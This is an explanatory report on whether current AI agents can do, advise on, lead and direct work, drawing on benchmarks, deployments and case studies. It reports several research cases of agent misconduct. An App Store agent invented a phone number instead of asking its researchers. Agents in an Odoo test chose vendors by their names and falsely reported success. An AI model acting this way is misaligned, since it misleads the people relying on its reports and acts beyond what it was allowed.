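# Can Current AI Systems Advise and Direct Human Teams?

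## What counts as a general agent, as advice and as direction

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, using other software as it goes. It is built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code and instructions to tools. Agents now write most of the code at some AI laboratories, and a few companies have put agents in charge of shops with human staff. People disagree about whether one kind of system can do both jobs well. Some think today's systems are general agents, able to take on unfamiliar goals in many fields by whatever means each goal needs. Others think they are strong mainly at programming and other work that a computer can check automatically, and are much less useful to a human team. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "agent", "general", "advise"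 and "lead" in several senses.

"Agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion to the 1970s and find that it persists at the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools. Engineers have come closer to agreement. After collecting definitions, including 211 from Twitter users, the programmer Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (LLM stands for large language model). Willison adds that business people often use the word to mean a replacement for a member of staff, but the engineers' definition leaves open whether a system could do such a job.

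### From language model to agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It can look up a price or send an order only with a second program around it, which engineers call the harness.

Suppose someone opening a small shop asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of paper bags. The harness first assembles a text, called the context, from standing instructions (the system prompt), the owner's request and anything the agent's memory holds from earlier work. From this text the model produces a request to use a tool, here a web search. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model processes the longer text and produces its next request, perhaps to open one supplier's price list, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a request. The loop needs little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026)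 describes a research prototype whose complete loop takes 18 lines. The model has to choose each next step well, and the tools determine what it can read or change.

The growing conversation serves as the agent's short-term memory. Willison considers additional tools the most promising approach to long-term memory, and these might let the agent write notes and read them back. This arrangement works less well on long jobs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-day run in which an agent could no longer find account credentials that the researchers had given it.

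### Code as product and as means

A command line is a much more general tool than the others because the agent can use it to run any program it writes, so skill at programming may matter well beyond software.

A code generator is a system whose useful output is programs, written to a person's specification. If the shop owner asks for a website and receives its code, the program is the product. If the owner asks for forty chairs at the lowest price, and the agent writes a script that compares suppliers and places the order, the product is the order. The owner never sees the script and has no use for it. An agent can also make a booking or analyze last month's sales by writing code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats code used this way as the medium in which agents reason and act, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers this use in a separate chapter on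 agents that work across many tasks and environments.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested an agent in a fictional company built inside Odoo, a business program that handles sales, stock, purchasing and personnel. The agent had a command line, the database login and examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation. In one task, it had to fill two customers' orders, one for 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000 and the other for 30 within 10 days for $9,000, while keeping a gross margin of at least 25% and holding down procurement costs. A separate program then compared the company's database with the correct end state. On ten easy tasks, such as entering a sales order or picking the cheapest vendor, the agent reliably scored above 80% with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the researchers added decisions and constraints,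 performance broke down with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Some of the failures had little to do with programming. Under a policy to buy only from American vendors, the agent selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern", although the database listed each vendor's country. The script was valid code, and the agent reported success, as it did in almost every run. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to feedback, since faulty code triggers an error message but a breach of purchasing policy does not. Both models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. With any model, however, a script can run correctly and still place the wrong order, so success at programming does not automatically transfer to the work that programs serve.

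### Range and role

A system's range is the variety of goals it can handle, and its role is the part it plays in other people's work. Range and role vary independently, and much imprecise talk about "AI managers" comes from confusing them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate generality and autonomy on separate scales from 0 to 5. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy because it handles city traffic by itself, but 2 for generality because all it can do is drive. They give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

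Software that directs people can be narrower still. In its early days, Uber sent each rider the closest free driver. Uber says its software now waits a few seconds to collect several requests, then looks for the matches that shorten the overall wait. In the company's example, two riders who would have waited 2 and 9 minutes each wait 4 minutes instead. This software tells drivers where to go, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing them a letter. Amazon also uses software to direct thousands of warehouse workers. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), automated systems on gig work platforms control pay, task allocation, performance monitoring and account suspensions. Fully directing a team means setting other people's goals, assigning their work, following up on it and correcting it. Platform software assigns work and does much of the following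 up, but the company sets the goals beforehand.

How common it is for software to manage workers depends on what one counts. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey's list of 15 tools ran from shift scheduling to performance leaderboards, and included tools that contained no AI. Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports in *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* that 10% of workers in its German sample and 20% in its Spanish sample get their shifts or working time through a digital device, and that only 4% and 11% respectively follow automated instructions.

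A wide range of abilities does not determine an agent's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. Its example is one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In the most cautious design, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. In a looser design, the user and the agent divide a plan between them. In a still looser one, the agent plans and carries out the research itself and consults the user about preferences or missing information. An agent in a modest role may therefore be capable of a larger one, and putting an agent in charge of something is no evidence that it does the job well.

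Agents also differ in how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniaBench*, tested leading models on many kinds of application and found that the models' strengths differed by domain. A model with a good average score can therefore still do badly in some fields.

### Five roles in one shop

The shop can serve to keep the roles apart. Its owner could use the same agent in all of them.

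An agent is **doing a task** when, at the owner's request, it orders 500 paper bags or enters the opening hours on a map service. The owner has already chosen the goal, and anyone can see whether the agent has reached it. The agent needs to use its tools competently and have some way to catch its own errors.

**Advising.** An agent advises when it recommends what people should do and leaves the decision to them. Suppose a business owner asks which of two premises to rent, one on the high street or a cheaper one round the corner. No database holds the right answer. The agent has to establish what this owner can afford to lose, pick out the few facts that matter, and convey how certain it is so that the owner can judge whether to follow the advice. Even a sound recommendation achieves nothing if the owner misreads or ignores it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" when a system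 can affect the world only through human intermediaries, and they contrast a financial program that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Advising needs few tools, and a plain chatbot can attempt it, so it is not simply a harder form of doing tasks.

**Leading a task.** An agent leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. Here, the owner says only that the shop should be selling online by the first of the month. The agent must work out the steps, keep track of them for days, recover when one fails, and recognise when it needs a decision or fact that only the owner can provide.

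Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent a job of this kind, which was to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Programming was the smaller part of the job. The agent also had to write and host a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's forms and see the app through review. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. However, Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up when it should have asked the researchers.

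That agent led its task without telling anyone what to do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) uses "Leads" in the same sense for level 4 of its 0-to-5 automation scale, at which AI completes most of a task end to end while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. A statement that AI leads some share of a laboratory's research is therefore about who does the work, not about whether AI can lead people.

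**Directing other agents.** The owner's agent might hand the bookkeeping to one agent, the website to another and the search for suppliers to a third. Products such as Claude Code already work this way, as Willison notes, with one model setting the goal for another. The agent in charge now has to get results from work it does not do itself. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into turning a vague goal into interdependent tasks, assigning each to a suitable worker, watching progress, revising the plan when conditions change, and keeping the person who set the goal informed. In the paper's formal model, the manager can inspect, split, add, remove and assign tasks and send messages, while the workers complete the tasks. An agent that is good at the worker's actions may not be good at the manager's. For example, an agent that builds excellent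 websites may, when put in charge, fail to notice that the website lists stock the supplier agent never ordered.

**Directing people.** Masters and colleagues use the same action to assign tasks to human and AI workers. Their model allows for workers who put their own tasks before the common goal or change their behaviour over time. The owner's agent would have to deal with both in directing two sales assistants, who could also refuse a shift, misunderstand a message, fall ill, or know the customers better than the manager does. Nor could the agent restart an assistant when something goes wrong, as it can a subordinate program.

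Employees also have rights, and somebody must answer when a manager violates them. In the OECD survey, managers whose firms use management software most often cited unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a concern (28%). Convention No. 193 of the International Labour Organization, adopted in June 2026, lets platform workers request a written explanation of significant automated decisions against them and, as Human Rights Watch reports, a review with appropriate human involvement. An agent that manages staff in a real shop, as at Andon Market, faces all these demands. Ride-hailing software avoids most of them, partly because the company has reduced the software's instructions to a few standard kinds, which is harder to do for a shop assistant's work.

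### Benchmarks, deployments and case studies

Evidence about these roles comes in three forms, which support different conclusions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It lets researchers compare how often systems succeed under equal conditions, but it cannot show how they handle less precisely specified work. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores can overstate ability, because developers can train for any task precise enough to score, and understate it, because an agent may fail at an unrelated obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors. One widely cited benchmark measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind the best-known version, from the evaluation group METR, miss much of what research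 involves, such as coordinating five projects at once.

A deployment, meaning the use of a system for real work, can show what people use the system for and what goes wrong when real customers and money are involved. It seldom shows how much the system contributed, because there is usually no comparable work done without it and often no record of human help. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, where the main purpose was to fix the flaws rather than to establish what the agents could do.

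A case study follows an agent through one or a few long tasks and examines the record of its actions. It can show that something is possible and how it happened, but a single success gives little indication of how the next attempt would go or how good the result is. The app that Apple approved, for example, has a sound switch that does nothing. How to interpret a case study depends heavily on human intervention, meaning any point at which a person prompts or corrects the agent, approves its actions, or does something the agent was meant to do itself. The App Store agent needed five interventions. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four to Apple's rules or a harness crash, and one, the lost credentials, to the agent. They acknowledge that attributing the crash to the infrastructure was a judgement call, and they found that other case studies rarely include the reasoning behind such decisions.

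## Three answers and the reasons for them

There are three views of current AI, and an agent that gets an app into Apple's App Store but makes up a phone number along the way can support any of them. The generalist view is that current systems are already general agents, and that the phone number is the kind of mistake a new employee makes. The human-direction view is that they carry out work and advise on it well, but people must still decide what is worth doing. The checkability view is that they are strong where a computer can check the result, as with a program, and much weaker elsewhere. Several prominent writers hold parts of more than one view, and some of them wrote before the strongest current models came out.

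### The generalist view

Around the turn of 2026, the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who had no coding experience, spent two weeks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hashim reports in Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* that the agent drafted a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, booked theatre tickets to fit a calendar, and built tools that should save Hashim's colleagues about half a day of work a week. Few people would call these programming jobs, but they are all done through software, which an agent that can write and run programs can operate. Hashim says the question to ask of any job is "can this be done digitally?"

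The argument has four steps:

1. Most office work takes place in software, such as email, spreadsheets, databases and websites.
2. Almost anything a person does in software, an agent can do by running a program or controlling the screen.
3. Current agents write programs and control screens well.
4. Current agents can therefore do most office work.

The argument covers only the means of acting. Someone who processes invoices also has to notice which ones look wrong, and an agent could satisfy the first three steps without being able to do that. To address this, people who hold the generalist view cite evidence that skill at programming carries over to other work and that the same models now do well in many unrelated fields.

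Ivanov and colleagues cite two experiments suggesting that coding skills carry over to other work, although their own agent struggled with complicated orders in a fictional company. In one, agents that acted by running Python scripts had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that called tools in a fixed format. In the other, adding code to a model's training text improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%. Sam Partee, a co-founder of the AI company Arcade.dev, goes further in *Coding Agents Are the Foundation for Every Agent You'll Ever Build* (2026), arguing that any agent needs stored files, access to tools and the ability to try again for complex work, and that coding agents already have them.

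The policy writer Dean Ball believes that the coding agents he used meet some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means a system at least as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. He was persuaded by the range of tasks they did for him. In one month, according to Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, he used them to send and track invoices, gather and analyze state bills on AI, predict American corn yields from climate and satellite data, and replicate three machine-learning papers. After the two weeks with Claude Code, Hashim wrote that it is not AGI and compared it to someone smart on their first day of work.

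Both were using models from late 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, strengthened the case for the generalist view. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He presented this as a personal belief and left readers to decide for themselves (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Because the term is so loose, results matter more than whether a model is called AGI.

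OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments that it has to work out for itself. Astra also helped improve a result on closely spaced prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and it then fell to 186 with Astra's help. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. On a test of reading printed string-quartet scores, where 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.84 and the previous model 0.19.

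A model that only generated code would not read sheet music, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing the "unfamiliar goals" in the definition of a general agent. But each of these tests has an answer key, a proof or some other definite measure of success, so they can't measure how well the model does work that lacks one.

The launch offered mostly testimony about such work. In a quotation OpenAI chose for its launch page, Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, said that Astra separates documents from established records and points out unsupported assumptions, as a discerning lawyer would. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), counted Astra among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Its testers had Astra choose and train models, label data, estimate costs, keep to budgets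 and run 20 to 50 other agents at a time. They estimated that one agent costs about $6 an hour, based on 33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens, and compared the work to that of a junior engineer paid $200 to $1,000 a day. Their account is enthusiastic and has no comparison group, but it describes a system that organises work as well as doing it. Axios cautioned at the launch that it was not yet clear how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

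Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, extends the generalist view to managing people. "We are quite sure that A.I. will have the capabilities to be managers," its co-founder Axel Backlund told Observer. The other founder, Lukas Petersson, has said the aim is to automate every part of an organisation and learn from the parts that fail. The founders expect AI to become able to manage, and they opened their shop partly to find out how far off that is.

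### The human-direction view

Much of the case for keeping people in charge of direction comes from the companies that build the agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's employees take on larger responsibilities as they gain experience. A new engineer might be told to fix a broken export button. With more experience, the same engineer is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, such as what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says that Claude can now find its own method for solving an underspecified engineering problem, and can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The company still sees large gaps between Claude and its staff in choosing goals.

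According to Anthropic, people still have an advantage in research taste and judgment: picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising when an approach is a dead end. These judgments affect the value of all the work that follows. If the question is wrong, an agent that runs a hundred experiments in a night produces a hundred useless results, and the faster it works, the more work a bad question wastes. Even in the project that Anthropic presents as its first demonstration of Claude doing open-ended research from end to end, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

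*Building an AI-native engineering team*, OpenAI's advice to its customers, follows the same division. It sorts each stage of software development into work to delegate to an agent, work for people to review, and work for people to own. In planning, the agent reads a specification, compares it with the existing code and points out ambiguities. Engineers check its findings and estimate the effort. Priorities, long-term direction, sequencing and trade-offs "remain human-led", although teams may ask the agent for options. Under this scheme, the agent advises on strategy and does most of the lower-level work.

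The guide mixes two reasons for this arrangement. The first is that some challenges exceed the abilities of current models. This is a factual claim and may be out of date, since the guide's figures on those abilities are from August 2025. The second is that final responsibility for planning and product direction stays with the organisation. A company could sensibly keep that rule even if its agents planned better than its staff, so the rule is not evidence that they plan worse.

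Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, draws a similar division from the user's side. *Management as AI superpower*, published in One Useful Thing, describes a class of mostly executive MBA students who had four days to create a startup. Few had ever coded. They used agents to build the prototype and chatbots for market research, pitching and financial models, and by Mollick's estimate they got about ten times further than earlier students had in a semester. That estimate is a teacher's impression, and the class had no control group. Mollick credits the students' success largely to their skill at telling the AI what they wanted, which came from their experience in management and in their own fields.

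Mollick's reasoning about when to delegate can be written as a formula. Let *H* be the hours a person needs to do a job alone, *A* the hours that person spends instructing an agent and checking its work, and *p* the chance that the work is good enough. Someone who tries the agent once, and does the job personally if it fails, spends *A* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average. Delegating therefore saves time when *p* is greater than *A*/*H*. If a job takes one hour and instructing and checking take half an hour, the agent has to succeed more than half the time. If a job takes ten hours and instructing and checking take three, a success rate above 30% is enough. Expertise makes delegating more likely to save time, because an expert gives clearer instructions, which raises *p*, and spots errors faster, which lowers *A*.

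The formula doesn't require a human delegator, so an agent could apply it to its own subordinate agents. But it depends on people for the knowledge of what they want. Mollick compares instructions for an agent to a film director's shot list or the Marines' standard five-paragraph order, all of which turn what is in one person's head into someone else's actions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described the same limit from experience in an April 2026 talk. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as feeling like "a bottleneck" in knowing what to build, why it is worth doing and how to direct the agents.

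The argument is that agents have made work easy to carry out, but the work's value depends on its aim and on stopping when it fails, and people still judge both better. Agents should therefore do the work and offer advice while people choose the goals. People could lose this advantage in judgment as models improve. A more durable version of the argument is that people are entitled to choose the goals because the goals are theirs, whatever the measurements of ability show. A shop's owner decides whether the shop should make money or give work to the neighbourhood because it is the owner's shop, however good an agent's judgment becomes.

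### The checkability view

Karpathy is also the best-known advocate of the idea that AI is strong mainly where a computer can check its work. His November 2025 essay *Verifiability* begins with the computers of the 1980s, which automated jobs such as typing and bookkeeping because a programmer could write down every step. Developers produce today's AI by setting an objective and letting a computer search for a system that meets it. The jobs most open to automation are therefore those in which a computer can check whether an attempt has met the objective.

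The training method behind this argument is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, much of it written by people, and so tends to imitate what people write. They then give it problems. Toner describes the basic cycle in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025). The model writes out a line of reasoning and an answer, and the training program adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the older method it is named after needs a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. With verifiable rewards, that second model is optional.

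Suppose a model has to write a program that calculates the sales tax on a basket of goods, and the developers have 200 baskets with the correct totals. The model writes 64 versions, and a computer tests each one on all the baskets. Checking all 64 might take a few seconds. If nine versions get every total right, training shifts the model towards the reasoning that led to those nine, and nobody has to explain what was good about them. For a task such as writing a marketing plan, an expert has to do the checking. Mollick mentions a study in which experts needed about an hour to check a single piece of professional work. At that rate, checking 64 attempts at one problem would take an expert 64 hours, and training may involve a very large number of problems.

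Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says this difference in cost is the main reason developers concentrate on code and mathematics. Tests can show whether a program works and how fast it runs, and proof-checking software can validate a proof. When grading is automatic, computing power largely determines how long training can continue. Automatic grading also helps after training, because a system can attempt a problem many times and submit the best answer. OpenAI's o3 model made 1,024 attempts at each problem when it scored 88% on an early version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, though OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them. Reinforcement learning can also take a system beyond human performance, whereas a system that only imitates human text tends towards the human level.

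"Checkable" here means easy to check, whether or not the task has a single correct answer. A poem that has to meet certain constraints has no single correct answer, but a reader can quickly see whether it meets them. A task may also be quite objective and still be hard to train on. One of Toner's examples is a proposed route for making a chemical, which either works or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory experiment.

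Karpathy says a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts, and have each attempt rewarded automatically. Managing a shop meets none of these conditions. Suppose a manager gives the Saturday shifts to the newer of two assistants. The manager can't rerun that Saturday, because the assistants remember what happened, and there are only 52 Saturdays in a year. The decision is also hard to reward automatically, because the takings depend on the weather as well as the rota, and the other assistant's resentment may not show until they resign months later. A developer could let the model practise on simulated staff, but the reward would then measure how well it manages the simulation rather than real people.

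Some judgments take far longer to test than a manager's. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gives an example from the history of astronomy in the introduction to a March 2026 interview, *Terence Tao*. Copernicus's model, which put the sun at the centre of the solar system but gave the planets circular orbits, was less accurate than Ptolemy's older earth-centred model. A training program that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's. Astronomers who stayed with the sun-centred theory, which was the better one, relied on judgment that, Patel argues, we don't understand well enough to describe, let alone turn into a reward.

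The strengths and weaknesses of current systems fit this account, at least loosely. In April 2026, The Decoder reported Karpathy's observation that OpenAI's free voice assistant fumbles simple questions while the best coding agent it sells can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. But this compares a neglected free product with the company's most expensive one, so differences between the models could explain much of the gap. Ivanov and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving one model both kinds of work in their fictional company. When asked to handle an employee's holiday request under a policy that days off should be consecutive, the agent proposed a broken-up schedule and reported success. The researchers suggest that training on code, where errors show up at once, had in effect taught the models to treat a task as complete once the program runs, but they did not test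 this explanation by training a model differently.

Vivek Haldar explains the lead in programming differently. The people who build AI models are programmers, so when they improve a model's coding, they are its first users, experience its frustrations directly, and use it to build the next model. No other profession has this arrangement. On Haldar's account, other fields lag partly because the builders do not work in them, and close attention from accountants or shop managers might narrow the gap even without an automatic check.

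### What each side can reply

The dispute between the generalist and checkability views is largely about spillover, or how much training on checkable work improves performance on other work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the generalist side in February 2026. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described models advancing from the level of a smart high-school student to professional work, with code further ahead and the frontier "a little bit uneven". Patel objected that if models need checkable tasks, they aren't general. Amodei answered that there was already plenty of generalization, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Amodei also thought that AI could automate a software engineer's whole job even if no one could check a whole company. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees,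 adds that many jobs that can't be checked as a whole are made up of checkable parts.

Toner gives reasons to expect some skills to spill over into other tasks. A model trained on mathematics learns to notice a mistake, go back and try another way, and it learns to break a problem into smaller ones. Both habits are useful almost anywhere. Developers can also extend the checks by having one model grade another's work. People can often recognise good work that they could not produce, as managers do, and models may be able to do the same. But the grades may not match what the developers care about. Toner's best guess in 2025 was that automatic checks would reach only a small proportion of what people want from AI, and that enough skill would spill over for small, hand-made sets of examples to cover much of the rest. Toner did not know whether one set could serve for something as broad as managing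 an online business, or whether developers would need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

Holders of the checkability view can answer that people have expected broad ability to follow from narrow successes before. Patel once asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. Three years later, in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel said Sanderson had been right, and that AI was progressing faster in mathematics than in any other field. The same caution applies to Astra's best scores, since they come from tests with definite answers. But Astra's scores alone can't settle the matter. It got 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding test of command-line work. That is far below its score in mathematics, even though programs are easy to check. A benchmark's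 designers decide how hard it is, so a gap between scores in two fields may be due more to the tests than to the fields.

The range of checkable work has also grown. In April 2025 the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov wrote, in a passage that Willison quoted, that reinforcement learning works only where developers can assign a reward to the result. His examples were mathematics, logic, code and, as a recent addition, factual questions that take several searches to answer. If the list keeps growing, the checkability view will still be true but will matter less each year.

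Anthropic gives the most telling reply to the human-direction view. It acknowledges that choosing problems may be the part of research that matters most, and that today's training methods may never produce that ability. But it argues that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Judgment may also be an ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Anthropic's own tests show its models getting better at picking the next step in an investigation. In March, Patel was impressed by judgment that nobody can put into words, but in November he said that AI might be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best human AI researchers, as Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.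 The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field. These forecasts imply that people still had the edge in late 2026.

People who favour human direction can reply that the generalists' examples begin with a person who wanted something. Hashim wanted theatre tickets, Ball wanted to know about corn yields, and the testers at Latent Space picked the tools they wanted to build. Ball thinks the agents may already qualify as AGI but expects that defining what good looks like, and persuading others to accept that definition, will remain a human job. OpenAI says that even Astra waits for the user on consequential decisions, though it goes ahead on sensible assumptions when a user does not answer a routine question. But Astra waits because OpenAI designed it to, which doesn't show how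 good its decisions would be if it went ahead.

They can reply to the checkability view that the check need not be automatic. A lawyer, for example, can read a draft contract and reject it. In Mollick's formula, work without an automatic check has a larger *A*, but it can still be worth delegating if the job is long enough. Mollick agrees that AI tools for programming matured early because code either works or doesn't, but he says programming is only the first profession to feel the change.

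On the human-direction view, people are better at choosing goals and machines at carrying them out. Karpathy's argument suggests a different division. If training on checkable results is what makes models strong, a model could become good at choosing goals wherever someone can easily score the choice, and stay unreliable at carrying out even clear instructions wherever nobody can score the result. The same would hold for advice, since an agent has had much more practice judging ways to sort a database faster than judging which of two premises to rent.

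### Where the views part on matters of fact

The three views lead to different expectations about the same kinds of work. The table lists what each argument implies, though no single author has committed to every entry.

| Point of fact | Generalist view | Human-direction view | Checkability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the agent's professional work outside programming? | Nearly as good as its programming | Good when a person specifies the job well | Noticeably worse where nothing checks it automatically |
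| Do people do better with its advice? | Yes, on most kinds of decision | Yes, if they can judge the advice and choose the goal themselves | Mainly on questions with a testable answer |
| Can it lead a long task? | Yes, from a brief request | Until it has to rank aims or abandon an approach | As long as errors show up quickly |
| Can it direct other agents? | Yes, in most fields | Yes, towards a goal that a person sets | Best in programming, where it can test their work |
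| Can it direct people? | It can already, or will soon | It can pass on and follow up work, but not decide what the work is for | Poorly, because results are slow and ambiguous |

The human-direction view and the checkability view often predict the same failure. If an agent plans a shop's next year badly, the cause could be a lack of judgment about aims or a lack of practice with results that take a year to arrive. Telling which requires cases where the two views make different predictions. Suppose an owner asks an agent to settle a quarrel between two assistants so that both are willing to work together again. The human-direction view predicts a better performance than the checkability view does, because a person has set the goal but no program can score the result. Now suppose the agent has to choose which of twenty possible changes to a website's code is worth pursuing to make the site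 load faster. Here the checkability view predicts the better performance, because the agent is choosing a direction but can try all twenty changes and time them.

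## How well AI systems do professional work other than programming

If the generalist view is right, an agent that programs well should be nearly as good at drawing a floor plan or preparing a sales forecast. Since 2025, researchers have built four large tests of such work. The best scores on these tests range from about 16% to almost 90%, and much of that spread comes from how they chose the tasks and who graded the results.

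### Office documents and freelance projects

GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. The AI gets a written request, often with reference files, and has to produce what a client or manager would expect, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal memo. Other professionals in the same occupation compare its version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under half.

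Scores rose quickly, but OpenAI had published 220 of the tasks, so developers could tune their models to them. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers, has extended the test with tasks it keeps private. Grok 4.6 scores 86.0% on the original tasks and 61.8% on Mercor's version, while Claude Fable 5 scores 78.6% and 65.3%. Among the top five models on Mercor's list, Fable 5 does worst on the original tasks and best on the new ones. Harder tasks would lower every model's score but would not obviously reverse the ranking, so some of the high scores on the original tasks probably reflect familiarity with them. However, Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tasks are needed. OpenAI has since made a second version of the test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026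 model, gained 6.2 points on it.

Freelance projects are usually bigger jobs. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game development, and represent more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours each. The agent gets the client's brief and files. For one project, it must make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company from only a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

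In October 2025 the best agent completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest published figure, 38 projects (15.8%) for Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1%, when evaluators had graded only 218 projects.) Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the 15.8% figure probably understates what agents can do now.

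Some of the increase comes from a better setup. Each agent now has a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticises its work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had $150 per project and the other models had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% on the $50 budget.

Even with a 15.8% success rate, trying the agent first on a 25-hour project saves time by Mollick's formula if instructing it and checking its work take less than four hours. This assumes that the client can tell good work from bad, which isn't always easy. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator. A client who looked only at that picture would not have known that the actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

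The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge and ran into the same difficulty. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human figure of about 3%. But the judge then passed far too many projects from two newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, against 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, against 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Checking a 3D model properly means opening it in the right program and inspecting the geometry, which current agents do poorly. Toner suggests that developers could extend training by having models grade one another, but in these fields a lenient judge would reward work that looks convincing even when it is flawed.

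### Using a computer and finishing a specialist's job

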